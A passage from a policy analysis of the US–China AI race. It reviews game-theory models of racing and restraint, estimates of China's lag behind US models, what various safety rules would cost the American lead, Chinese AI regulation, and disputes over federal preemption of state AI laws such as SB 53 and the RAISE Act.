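Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in their formulas one state always wins, even if both pause. A "pause" in the model is therefore closer to careful development than to the moratorium in the paper's subtitle. This makes the model more useful for judging ordinary safety rules than for judging an agreement under which nobody builds superintelligence.

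### Other models and the size of the trust zone

Models with different assumptions often produce the same pattern, in which racing prevails when the danger is low and restraint becomes possible as it grows. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety. They compare two patterns, racing and "pacing" (roughly, keeping development in step with safety). Only racing is an equilibrium at low risk, both are at intermediate risk, and only pacing is at high risk. They model profit-seeking companies but think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

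*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) contains a simpler game in which players are either always safe or always unsafe. Unsafe play is the only stable outcome if the maximum risk of disaster is below 51.5%, safe play is the only one if it is above 92.1%, and both are stable in between. These figures are high because a disaster in that game wipes out only the winnings of the player who took the risk. Similarly, if C is set to 0 in the worked example, a state would match the other's restraint only if the risk from racing exceeded 44%.

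Restraint is harder to sustain in a model from RAND, an American research organization. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) assume that if either country accelerates, both suffer the full expected harm, whichever country wins. The states are in a prisoner's dilemma if the extra chance of winning from accelerating alone, multiplied by the advantage of coming first, is greater than that harm. For example, if accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 90% and coming first is worth 1 more than coming second, the expected harm has to exceed 0.4 for joint restraint to be stable. If one country accelerates, the other never gains from restraint, however great the harm, because its restraint doesn't reduce the danger.

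*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes players who race however large the shared catastrophe is, and presents this as a challenge to the intuition that a big enough disaster must eventually deter everyone. The worked example shows one way size can stop mattering. If a racer were certain to beat a restrained rival, a state's restraint would leave the risk at 15%, and C would lower the state's payoff by the same amount whether it raced or held back. Fear of catastrophe therefore restrains a state only if the state believes its own choice changes the odds.

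Restraint can be easier when countries choose repeatedly. Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until one of them builds AGI, with both earning returns on their ordinary progress until then. Joint restraint can last if these returns are higher than in a race and if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, because each country then has a lot of future cooperation to lose. The threat that the other country will respond by accelerating permanently discourages each from accelerating first, but this threat weakens as AGI gets closer, when restraint would matter most. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise found that accounting for cumulative existential and systemic risks could create conditions for cooperation.

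### What rivals know about each other

*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that the effect of learning a rival's capability depends on how close the rivals are. Rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less, while those who discover that they are close may cut corners. This result qualifies Armstrong and colleagues' earlier finding that knowledge raises the risk, which seems to count against openness between rivals.

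A firm may also know how capable its rival is without knowing whether the rival has stopped. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms whose technology becomes more dangerous as it advances. Each can stop for good, but the other learns of it only after a delay. When the delay is long, a firm that stops can't count on a quick response from its rival, and racing forever becomes a stable outcome that ends in certain disaster. When each firm sees immediately that the other has stopped, that outcome disappears. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that hidden progress makes breaking away more tempting, because a firm that can develop capabilities internally for some time before its rival sees them can build a larger lead before the rival responds.

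One version of the model in *Racing to Ruin* also allows for the suspicion that a rival is irrational and will never stop. In this version, every equilibrium ends in disaster when trust is low. With moderate trust, the firms may either stop at once or race to disaster. With high trust, the chance that two rational firms race forever becomes very small. Faster detection does not always help, because a firm that expects to see quickly whether its rival has stopped may prefer to wait for the rival to go first. At moderate trust, speeding up detection can therefore destroy an agreement before further gains in speed restore it.

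### A rule that costs little speed

In the models by Armstrong and by Roussel and their colleagues, a state gives up speed in proportion to the safety it gains. Actual rules needn't work this way. For example, a duty to protect an AI model's files from theft may remove a lot of danger and cause little delay.

In the worked example, suppose a government adopts a light rule that cuts its firms' chance of winning from 50% to 45% against an unbound rival. The rival can leave its own firms unbound, with a 15% risk if they win, or adopt the same rule, which makes the chances equal again.

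If the rule removes all the risk from the firms it binds, binding is the best reply at any value of C. Against an unbound rival, binding gives 0.45 − 0.0825C, compared with 0.425 − 0.15C without the rule. The bound state wins slightly less often, but it has more safe wins because all its wins are safe. Binding also reduces the overall chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 8%. Against a bound rival, binding gives 0.5, and leaving firms unbound gives 0.4675 − 0.0825C.

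A light rule is unlikely to remove all the risk. If it removes half, binding is the best reply whatever the rival does once C exceeds about 0.26, still only about a quarter of the value of a safe win. The table gives the threshold for other combinations, including a rule that reduces speed by twice as much.

| Risk removed from the bound state's firms | Chance of winning falls to 45% | Chance of winning falls to 40% |
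|---|---|---|
| All (15% to 0) | Any C | C above 0.42 |
| Half (15% to 7.5%) | C above 0.26 | C above 1.8 |
| A tenth (15% to 13.5%) | C above 5.3 | C above 13.2 |

Whether a state should bind its firms without waiting for its rival therefore depends on how much the rule slows them and how much risk it removes. If a rule slows firms only a little and removes a lot of risk, the state gains from it even if the rival never follows, so the state is in neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a trust game. A rule that removes little risk is hard to justify unless catastrophe would be far worse than defeat.

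The example also shows why a severe rule can reduce risk less than a mild one. Against a racer, full restraint cuts the state's chance of winning from 50% to 10% and lowers the chance of catastrophe by only 1.5 percentage points. The light rule, which halves the risk if that state wins, lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than 3 points and the state's chance of winning by 5. If the danger comes from whichever state wins, a safe state has to stay in contention to reduce it. The 5-point drop is an assumption, though, and only evidence about how rules affect actual developers can replace it.

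### States, estimates and beliefs

These models of states all treat each country as a single player that decides how fast to go. Abraham and colleagues say explicitly that governments guide the choice and companies follow. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a country's decisions result from many smaller contests, such as the American electoral cycle, in which a party trying to keep power may favour short-term gains over the country's long-term interest.

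A government that relies on voluntary commitments departs even further from this assumption. It may prefer restraint, but each of its developers can change its mind, and a rival government has to take that into account. A binding rule is one way for a state to act more like the single player in the models. The developers are also in a game with each other. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who both indicated in January 2026 that they would favour a pause if all their competitors paused too. Those are the preferences of players in a trust game, though neither man has to act on them while no such pause is on offer.

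There is no agreed value for C or for the risk. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, regard loss of control as the default outcome if developers build superintelligence soon, and human extinction as the likely result. On that view, a state would do better to answer restraint with restraint even if catastrophe were no worse than defeat. Trump's remark that the risks are manageable suggests a much smaller risk. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, has sliders that let readers enter their own probability of doom.

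The assumption that restraint is perfectly safe is just as doubtful. Suppose a careful developer runs a 10% risk of catastrophe, compared with 15% for a racer. The value of C above which the worked example becomes a trust game then rises from about 2 to 7, because restraint removes less danger. Roussel and colleagues also end their game when the first state succeeds. In reality, the loser might still build its own system with fewer precautions, so the danger could continue even if the first system were safe.

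Analysts also disagree about W. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence, and that other analysts think espionage would make any advantage short-lived. If they are right, coming second would be less terrible than supporters of a race fear, and restraint would be the better choice at lower values of C.

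Governments act on their own estimates of these numbers, which may differ. Suppose that in the worked example one state puts C at 1 and the other puts it at 5. The first will race whatever its rival does. The second would restrain itself if the first did, but because the first races, its best response is to race too. The less worried state therefore determines the outcome, and persuading only one side of the danger would not be enough. Abraham and colleagues accordingly make cooperation depend on both sides sharing an assessment of the risks and each knowing that the other shares it.

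Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of C are rising. Their evidence includes the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, which attracted over 30,000 signatures, the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year, and the AI safety institutes that several governments then founded. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, over 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government in 2026 to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI. This is good evidence of concern among experts, but weaker evidence of the C on which governments act, since signing a declaration or founding an institute hardly slows a country's developers.

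Such disagreement matters less when the rule is light. The states that put C at 1 and at 5 would both gain from the rule that halves the risk in exchange for five points, and neither would have to trust the other or share its view of the danger.

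## What rules cost a country's lead

In the models of two competing states, a government gains by binding only its own firms if the rule removes much of the risk and slows the firms only a little. Whether an actual rule meets that test depends on how many months ahead the country's developers are and how many of those months the rule takes away. Several organizations have measured the lead. There is much less direct evidence on how far AI rules slow developers, so a good deal of the evidence has to come from other industries.

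### How far behind Chinese models are

Most leading American models are closed. The developer sells access over the internet but keeps the weights, which are the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. China's lag behind the United States is therefore largely the same as the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones.

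The research group Epoch AI, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have each expressed the lag in months. AISI's figure is in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

| Source | What it compared | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best US models, general ability | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
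| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed models, general ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| AISI | Two Chinese open-weight models and earlier closed ones, cyberattack skills | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier, general ability | April 2026 | About 8 months |

Epoch combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day, it finds the last date when the best American model scored no more than one point above that day's best Chinese model. For example, a Chinese model first surpassed OpenAI's GPT-4 in May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4 came out.

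Epoch AI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on what counts as catching up. The lag is four months if the older closed model must no longer be clearly better, allowing for statistical noise, and six months if the open model must have the higher score. The average gap over the period was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at the 14 points a year that Epoch says the frontier has gained since September 2024.

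AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short hacking tasks. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's best model from February. In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, which had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as an Anthropic model from the previous November. The Chinese models were much cheaper to run, and their safeguards barely interfered with the tests.

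The trend is unclear because the gap has narrowed on AISI's tests but widened a little on Epoch's index. AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models from most of 2025, while Epoch's average for open-weight models was three months up to October 2025. Results for a single model also vary with the test. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on AISI's short tasks and eight on CAISI's broader set.

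These methods probably understate the lead, because they date a model from its public release. The ChinaTalk newsletter analysis *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. Epoch notes that open-weight models also tend to do worse on tests whose questions are not public. A lead of seven to nine months is a reasonable estimate, somewhat less than the year President Trump claimed in November.

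Press reports often make the gap sound much smaller. Caixin Global (2026) reported a 2.7% difference between the top American and Chinese models, citing Stanford University's annual AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%, the lowest on record. As with the ranking that Abiri cites, a small percentage can represent many months of work. Epoch's 8-point gap, for example, is only about 5% of the leading model's score.

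Easy tests also hide differences between models. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg Businessweek analysis, reported that when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, the model practically matched Anthropic's most advanced one. In the magazine's trial, seven models built an online coffee shop, and most made every function work. Kimi K3 did it for $11.91 and Anthropic's Fable 5 for $48.99. The price difference is useful to a business choosing a supplier, but a task that nearly every model completes can't show which is most capable. When the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 on finding and exploiting software flaws, it trailed the leading US models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder.

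### Why followers catch up, and why chips hold them back

An AI developer needs fewer resources to follow the leaders than to lead. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers what a developer can do if its rivals have ten times as much computing power, roughly the position of many Chinese companies. Such a developer can invent better methods, reproduce the leaders' methods, or train on the output of the leaders' models.

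Followers are unlikely to catch up through invention alone, since richer companies can run more experiments and pay more for researchers. Copying the leaders' methods is more promising. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released the first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering, several rivals had their own within months. But a follower that learns of a new method still has to run its own training, which might take three months, and the leaders can copy the followers' ideas too.

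In distillation, a developer sends prompts to one model and uses the responses to train another, choosing the prompts if it wants to target particular skills (Center for a New American Security [CNAS], 2026). Developers often do this legitimately with their own models. In its essay, Epoch estimates, on evidence it considers patchy, that distillation lets a trailing developer get several times as much from its computing power, though probably not ten times. Distillation works less well for small models. DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5% on a test of graduate-level science questions. When researchers distilled it into smaller models, one with 32 billion weights scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%.

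According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic disclosed in February that Chinese companies had harvested answers from its models in 16 million exchanges, and in September it attributed 151 million exchanges to a single campaign by Alibaba. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences have cut the harvested data by 90% to 99%, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. A model that writes software has to show customers its edits and test runs, so rivals can still learn from those.

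Publishing a model's weights also shortens a lead over everyone else. In June 2026, a group that could not train a model could download GLM-5.2 and have roughly the hacking skills of the best American models from four months earlier. The developer cannot recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards.

The United States has about three-quarters of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China has 15%, according to War on the Rocks, a ratio of five to one. ChinaTalk puts the ratio at sixteen to one for each country's top developers, even counting the computers that Chinese companies rent abroad. US export controls on advanced chips help preserve this gap, though Chinese companies get around them by smuggling chips and renting foreign data centres. According to the Epoch essay, the gap is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years. It could narrow after that if China learns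 to make enough of its own chips.

Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they closed the loopholes in export controls and stopped distillation. Anthropic would benefit commercially from both measures, so its estimate deserves some caution. However, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also reported in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

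The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has tried to estimate the combined effect of these forces. According to ChinaTalk's summary, the way that abilities have grown with computing power in the past implies that a sixteenfold advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. Distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months, which leaves it close to the one that Epoch measures. The figure for distillation depends on scarce evidence, mostly from experiments with a few models, and other estimates vary. If it is roughly right, distillation closes about half of the gap that would otherwise separate Chinese developers from American ones, and Chinese developers would have less to copy if American progress slowed.

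A country that overtakes the leader can no longer copy the leader's discoveries, and others can copy its own. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down and stay ahead more easily than many people think, so it could regulate without waiting for an agreement with China.

### Whether a few months could be decisive

The opposing view is that a lead matters more than ordinary measurements suggest. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, as saying that the United States was only six to nine months ahead, "So really, every month counts". A few months would matter far more in an intelligence explosion, when AI would do much of the work of AI research. Anthropic expects progress to accelerate, partly because developers increasingly use AI to train new models. In April 2026 the Epoch essay called the benefit to research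 "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", but predicted that it would grow within a few years, perhaps enough to widen the gap even if neither side bought more chips.

If research speeds up tenfold once a developer's models reach some threshold, a developer that gets there seven months before its rival can do the equivalent of 70 months of research at the old pace before the rival reaches it. A rule that delays the leader by one month reduces this to 60. People who expect such an acceleration object to delays that others would regard as trivial, because a one-month delay loses ten months of progress. But the country still keeps six-sevenths of its advantage. The delay decides the contest only if the advantage needed to win is between 60 and 70 months, and nobody knows how large an advantage is needed.

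A rule that delays sales would still let a developer use a model for research inside the company, as it can for months before selling it. The delay would also keep the model away from rivals who want to distil it. A cap on training or on the use of AI in research, by contrast, would slow the acceleration directly. Such a cap would weaken the country's strategic position the most if the opponents are right about the stakes, but it would also remove the most danger if rapid acceleration is what makes AI hard to control.

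### Paperwork, testing, release and training

**Paperwork** mostly costs money, because a company can write reports while it continues training models. For example, 50 full-time compliance staff at $500,000 each would cost $25 million a year. That is 5% of revenue for a company that barely qualifies as a large developer under California's SB 53, and 0.25% for one with revenue of $10 billion. Paperwork delays development only if the same few engineers have to prepare the reports and build the models.

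Much larger figures appear in the political debate, but they usually measure something else. In November 2025, the chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimated that the federal government would gain about $600 billion by 2035 if it preempted state AI laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, and the total depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. His analysis counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, few of which concern frontier developers. The estimate is therefore mainly a forecast of how quickly American businesses will adopt AI, and does not show how much a law like SB 53 would slow the training of a model.

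Estimates of what the EU's AI Act would cost depend heavily on who made them. When the European Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it expected compliance to cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical "high-risk" system worth €170,000, such as software for screening job applicants, and verification to cost another €3,000 to €7,500. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organization receives money from technology companies, put the cost to the European economy at €31 billion over five years and predicted a fall of almost 20% in AI investment. Researchers behind the Commission's figures replied that the Center had misused them. Both estimates cover particular uses of AI and predate the Act's duties for general-purpose models, so neither establishes what a frontier developer pays.

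**Testing before release** delays a developer, and the size of the delay depends on whether it may keep training while it waits. Suppose a regulator takes one month to examine each new model. If the developer can work on the next model in the meantime, every release comes a month late but the interval between releases stays the same, so the lead in released models falls by one month in total. If the developer has to stop all training during the examination, the delays accumulate. A company that trains for four months and then waits for one works at 80% of its former pace, and a rival that kept working at the full pace would close a seven-month gap in 35 months. A rule with no fixed deadline is worse than either, because the developer can't plan around it.

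**Limits on release** do less damage to a lead than they seem to. ChinaTalk gives the example of American developers that hold each model back for an extra six months. If imitation moves Chinese developers forward by about six months, the delay sets them back about as far as it sets back American releases. The gap between released models then stays roughly the same, and the Americans still have better models in-house. The example is too simple to be a forecast, because Chinese companies would continue to train on their own chips and could still copy older models. They would also have more time to win customers. Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase already run Chinese models on locally hosted servers, El Financiero reports, and the American start-up Polsia cut its monthly AI bill from $1 million to $100,000 by switching to one. Polsia switched because of price, but a long delay would give other customers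 a second reason to switch, and American developers use the income from customers to pay for computing power.

A ban on publishing the weights of the most capable models would barely affect developers that already keep theirs closed. It would reduce US influence over the many businesses that want to run a model themselves, and leave more of that market to Chinese companies.

**Limits on training** would reduce the lead itself. If a sixteenfold advantage in computing power is worth 13 months, as the Institute for Progress estimates, each of its four doublings is worth a little over three. On this rough calculation, a rule that halved American developers' computing power would cut the hardware lead to just under ten months. If distillation still gave China back 6.5 months, about three would remain. If it gave back half the lead, as it does now, about five would remain. Cutting American computing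 power to a quarter would leave between zero and about three months.

A large proportional cut in computing shortens the American lead less than its size suggests, because each step in ability takes several times as much computing as the one before. But a fixed ceiling erodes more of that lead every year that rivals add chips, and once rivals reach the ceiling, American developers have no hardware advantage left.

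### Evidence from privacy and environmental law

The best-known evidence that regulation deters technology investment comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared venture capital deals in the EU with those in the United States before and after that date. Relative to American ventures, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by about 18% and the money raised in an average deal by about 40%. The comparison accounts for changes that affected both regions, such as a general rise in investment, but not for other changes that affected only Europe. The study also covered just the first months, when some investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would apply the law.

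Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Android store from 2016 to 2019 for *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*. They concluded that GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to disappear, and found that the number of new apps fell by half.

These large effects show that well-meant rules can do economic damage, but they carry over only partly to frontier AI. The GDPR applies to companies of all sizes, and a fixed legal cost that a large company can easily absorb can close a small one, whereas laws for frontier developers exempt small companies through thresholds for training compute and revenue. The GDPR also restricts what firms may do with personal data, which many apps need, so it resembles a limit on training more than a duty to report.

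Abiri draws the opposite lesson from environmental law, citing it to support his claim that good rules often speed companies up. In *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* (1995), Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued that well-designed environmental rules can lead companies to innovations that partly or more than fully repay the cost of compliance. They reasoned that pollution is often a sign of wasted material, and that a rule makes managers look for the waste. Their evidence was mostly case studies. In one collection of 181 measures to prevent waste at 29 chemical plants, only one increased costs overall. But the plants had chosen these measures themselves, and companies are likely to choose measures that save money. The figure shows that such savings exist, but not what happens when a rule forces every plant to meet a standard.

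Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato reviewed the later statistical research in *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (2017). They found that in the short run, strict rules can have small negative effects on trade, employment, productivity and plant location, mainly in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. Transport costs, access to customers and the quality of local workers matter much more. Rules lead to more innovation in clean technology, but the gains don't appear large enough to outweigh the costs for the companies concerned. This supports Abiri's view that rules seldom ruin an industry, but counts against the claim that they usually pay for themselves.

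Similarly, American AI developers probably would not leave over a modest rule, because they depend on local chips, capital and researchers. The comparison is limited, though, because a steel company can survive losing 1% of its sales, whereas on some views of AI, coming second by a month could be a disaster. Environmental rules led to cleaner technology rather than faster growth for the regulated firms. By analogy, an AI safety rule would be more likely to produce better safety tools than more capable models. Abiri reports that companies say good governance streamlines their development. That may be true where customers hesitate to buy a model they don't trust, but the evidence is the companies' own account, with no comparison group.

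### What China requires of its developers

Chinese law restricts AI companies, contrary to Trump's claim that "China has no guardrails." Under rules in force since 2022 and 2023, companies must file details of certain recommendation algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and label realistic synthetic media. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, govern services that generate text, images, audio or video for the Chinese public. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that threatens state power or national unity. Providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilize people must also pass a security assessment and file their algorithms.

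A technical document of February 2024 sets out the assessment. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, most of them about political content, discrimination, commercial violations and personal rights. In a sample of answers, at least 90% must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse. The company may not use a source of training data if more than 5% of it is illegal or harmful. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the filing process.

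China has since added requirements. Companies have had to label AI-generated content since September 2025, and rules on human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots, took effect in July 2026. A December 2025 draft of those rules would have required providers to remind users that they were talking to a machine, prompt them to take a break after two hours, and have a person take over if a user spoke of suicide.

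The government has also loosened its rules when they threatened the industry. The April 2023 draft of that year's measures covered research and development. It would have required companies to guarantee that their training data was truthful and accurate, which no developer of a large language model could do. It would also have given them three months to retrain a model that had produced forbidden content. The final version requires "effective measures" to improve the data, drops the three-month deadline and exempts research and development that does not provide services to the public in mainland China.

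That exemption matters most for catastrophic risk. A Chinese company can train a model of any size and use it internally without going through the assessment for public services. None of the measures described here requires the company to test, before training continues, whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon or could escape its developer's control. An official 2024 framework discusses loss of control, but it is guidance without penalties. SB 53, despite its weaknesses, covers the risks of a company's internal use of its models.

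Chinese developers face heavier requirements than American ones before they launch a chatbot, but lighter ones, or none, on the dangers that frontier AI laws address. The premise that rivals will not accept similar rules fits current Chinese law, but the Chinese government does not always put speed first. It has accepted delays to protect its control over information, and its changes to the 2023 draft suggest that it weighs the same trade-off as the US government.

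China's record is also weak evidence of how much rules slow AI development. Its developers have remained about seven months behind under a system that requires assessment before release, which would be controversial in the United States. They might have been closer without it. But the research exemption let them keep training while they waited, and the chip shortage is a more obvious explanation for their lag.

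### Which rules put a lead at risk

Duties to publish a safety framework, report incidents, protect whistleblowers and give an auditor access are very unlikely to make the United States lose its lead. They require money and staff, and frontier developers have plenty of money. Even if all of these duties together delayed each release by two weeks, a seven-month lead would shrink only once, by about 7%. An official who rejects them because of China would need evidence of a delay many times longer, which neither the CCIA's estimate nor the European ones provide.

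Some binding rules would probably lengthen the lead, such as requirements to protect model weights against theft and to detect customers who collect a model's answers to train their own. If distillation of this kind shortens the US lead over China by 6.5 months, blocking a third of that effect would add about two months to the lead, enough to offset the delay from a fairly demanding period of testing. Companies already have a reason to take some of these precautions, but each also wants to sell access, and a company that guards its model poorly shrinks a lead that also benefits the others.

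Requiring tests before release is likely to lose a country little of its lead if the regulator must decide within weeks and the developer can keep training in the meantime. It becomes a serious risk to that lead when approval has no deadline, when training has to stop, or when a delay of many months deprives developers of the income that pays for their chips. The effect depends on the details of the law, so general arguments for or against "licensing" are little help in judging a particular proposal.

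The race argument is strongest against strict limits on training. A moderate proportional cut might leave a country a few months ahead, but a fixed ceiling that rivals did not share would eventually erase its lead, and a long halt would erase it within a year unless China slowed as well. A government that wants such limits has to believe that the danger justifies the loss, or get its rival to accept limits too.

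## What governments have decided, and other reasons they hold back

Requiring firms to publish a safety framework or report incidents would barely reduce the United States' lead, yet the federal government has opposed state laws that require little else. Either officials overestimate how much these requirements would reduce the lead, or fear of a rival isn't their only reason for holding back. Five other reasons are plausible, and each would produce a different pattern of government decisions.

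| Possible cause | What to expect if it matters most |
|---|---|
| Fear of a rival | Officials resist rules roughly in proportion to how much they slow developers, and guard the country's other advantages just as carefully |
| Company lobbying and campaign money | Bills lose the parts that companies dislike most, whatever the rival is doing |
| Uncertainty about what to require | Officials ask for more study, prefer disclosure to fixed standards, and act where the harm and the remedy are clear |
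| Dependence on AI investment | Governments that rely most on AI companies for growth regulate them least |
| Ideology | Votes follow party, and the same politicians oppose binding rules on other technology |
| Conflict between federal and state power | Officials argue about who may make a rule more than about what it says |

Officials' stated reasons can't settle why governments hold back, because a company with a commercial objection, or a politician who dislikes regulation in general, can also cite competition with China. It is more informative to compare decisions where foreign competition was similar but something else differed.

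### One governor, two bills

California's bill SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. It would have required developers to be able to shut such a model down completely, hire outside auditors every year, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He wrote in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He wanted rules based on evidence about actual risks. He also cited the danger to innovation and noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. But he disagreed that a state had no role in addressing AI's national security implications.

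Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. Competition with China had not eased. If anything it looked closer, because DeepSeek had released its R1 model in January 2025. But the new bill left out the shutdown and audit requirements, and a group of experts Newsom had convened had recommended transparency rules. Company opposition had also softened. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed SB 1047, whereas Anthropic endorsed SB 53. A smaller loss of speed, less uncertainty and weaker lobbying could each explain why Newsom signed, but they changed together, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

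New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way before it became law. The version legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that dropped the prohibition and brought the text close to SB 53. From January 2027, developers must publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours. Hochul said that New York was building on California's law while the federal government lagged behind. Illinois followed in 2026 with a similar law, SB 315.

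State legislators of both parties give the same reason as Hochul. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, quotes Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, who called the states "laboratories of democracy" and argued that they stepped in because Congress had not acted.

### Washington against the states

Under federal preemption, a valid federal law overrides state laws that conflict with it. Congress can write preemption into a statute or leave courts to infer it. A federal rule can set a floor, which lets states demand more, or a ceiling, which doesn't. Congress can also bar state rules without putting any federal duty in their place.

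In 2025 the Senate considered a provision in the budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Senator Ted Cruz was its main champion, but it lost virtually all its support before the vote, according to StateScoop's *Senate kills off proposed moratorium on state AI law enforcement* (2025). On 1 July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Biometric Update's *US lawmaker advances new AI regulation bill amid battles over oversight* describes resistance from governors and senators of both parties.

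Fewer senators wanted to regulate AI than the count suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove the provision once it was clear that it would fail, and removing it placed no duty on any company. But the vote does show that the race with China was not a strong enough argument to persuade a Republican Senate to take power away from the states.

The Trump administration then tried to limit state regulation of AI without Congress. Executive Order 14365, which the president signed on 11 December 2025, first says that the United States is in a race with adversaries and that its companies must be free of cumbersome regulation to win. It also objects to a patchwork of 50 sets of rules, to state laws that allegedly force ideological bias into models, and to states regulating beyond their borders. The order's official reasons therefore include ideology and a dispute over federal power as well as fear of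 a rival.

An executive order directs federal officials and cannot repeal a state law, so this one relies on lawsuits and funding restrictions. It told the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July 2026, the FTC proposed a statement that federal rules implicitly override a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no authority to preempt state law.

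The pressure had uneven results. New York enacted the RAISE Act after the order. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a law based on notices, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department. EPIC said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". Broadband Breakfast reported that Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont signed a broad AI law the same month, despite a veto request from the CCIA, the technology trade group.

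The clearest intervention was in Utah. Fiefia's bill, HB 286, had almost the same compute and revenue thresholds as SB 53. Large developers would have had to publish a safety plan, report incidents to a state office by the same deadline as in California, and publish a child protection plan if they ran a popular chatbot that minors could use. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that on 12 February 2026 the White House office that deals with state governments wrote to the Utah Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered the bill "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Keith reports that Fiefia withdrew it and plans to bring it back.

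Concern about slowing developers down is a poor explanation for that letter, because a developer that already complied with SB 53 would have had little extra to do apart from the child protection plan. The word "unfixable" also suggests that the administration objected to a state making such a law at all. Its worry about a patchwork of state laws has some basis. By the CCIA's count, legislators introduced 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, though most did not become law. But states that pass nearly identical laws create much less of a patchwork than states whose laws contradict each other.

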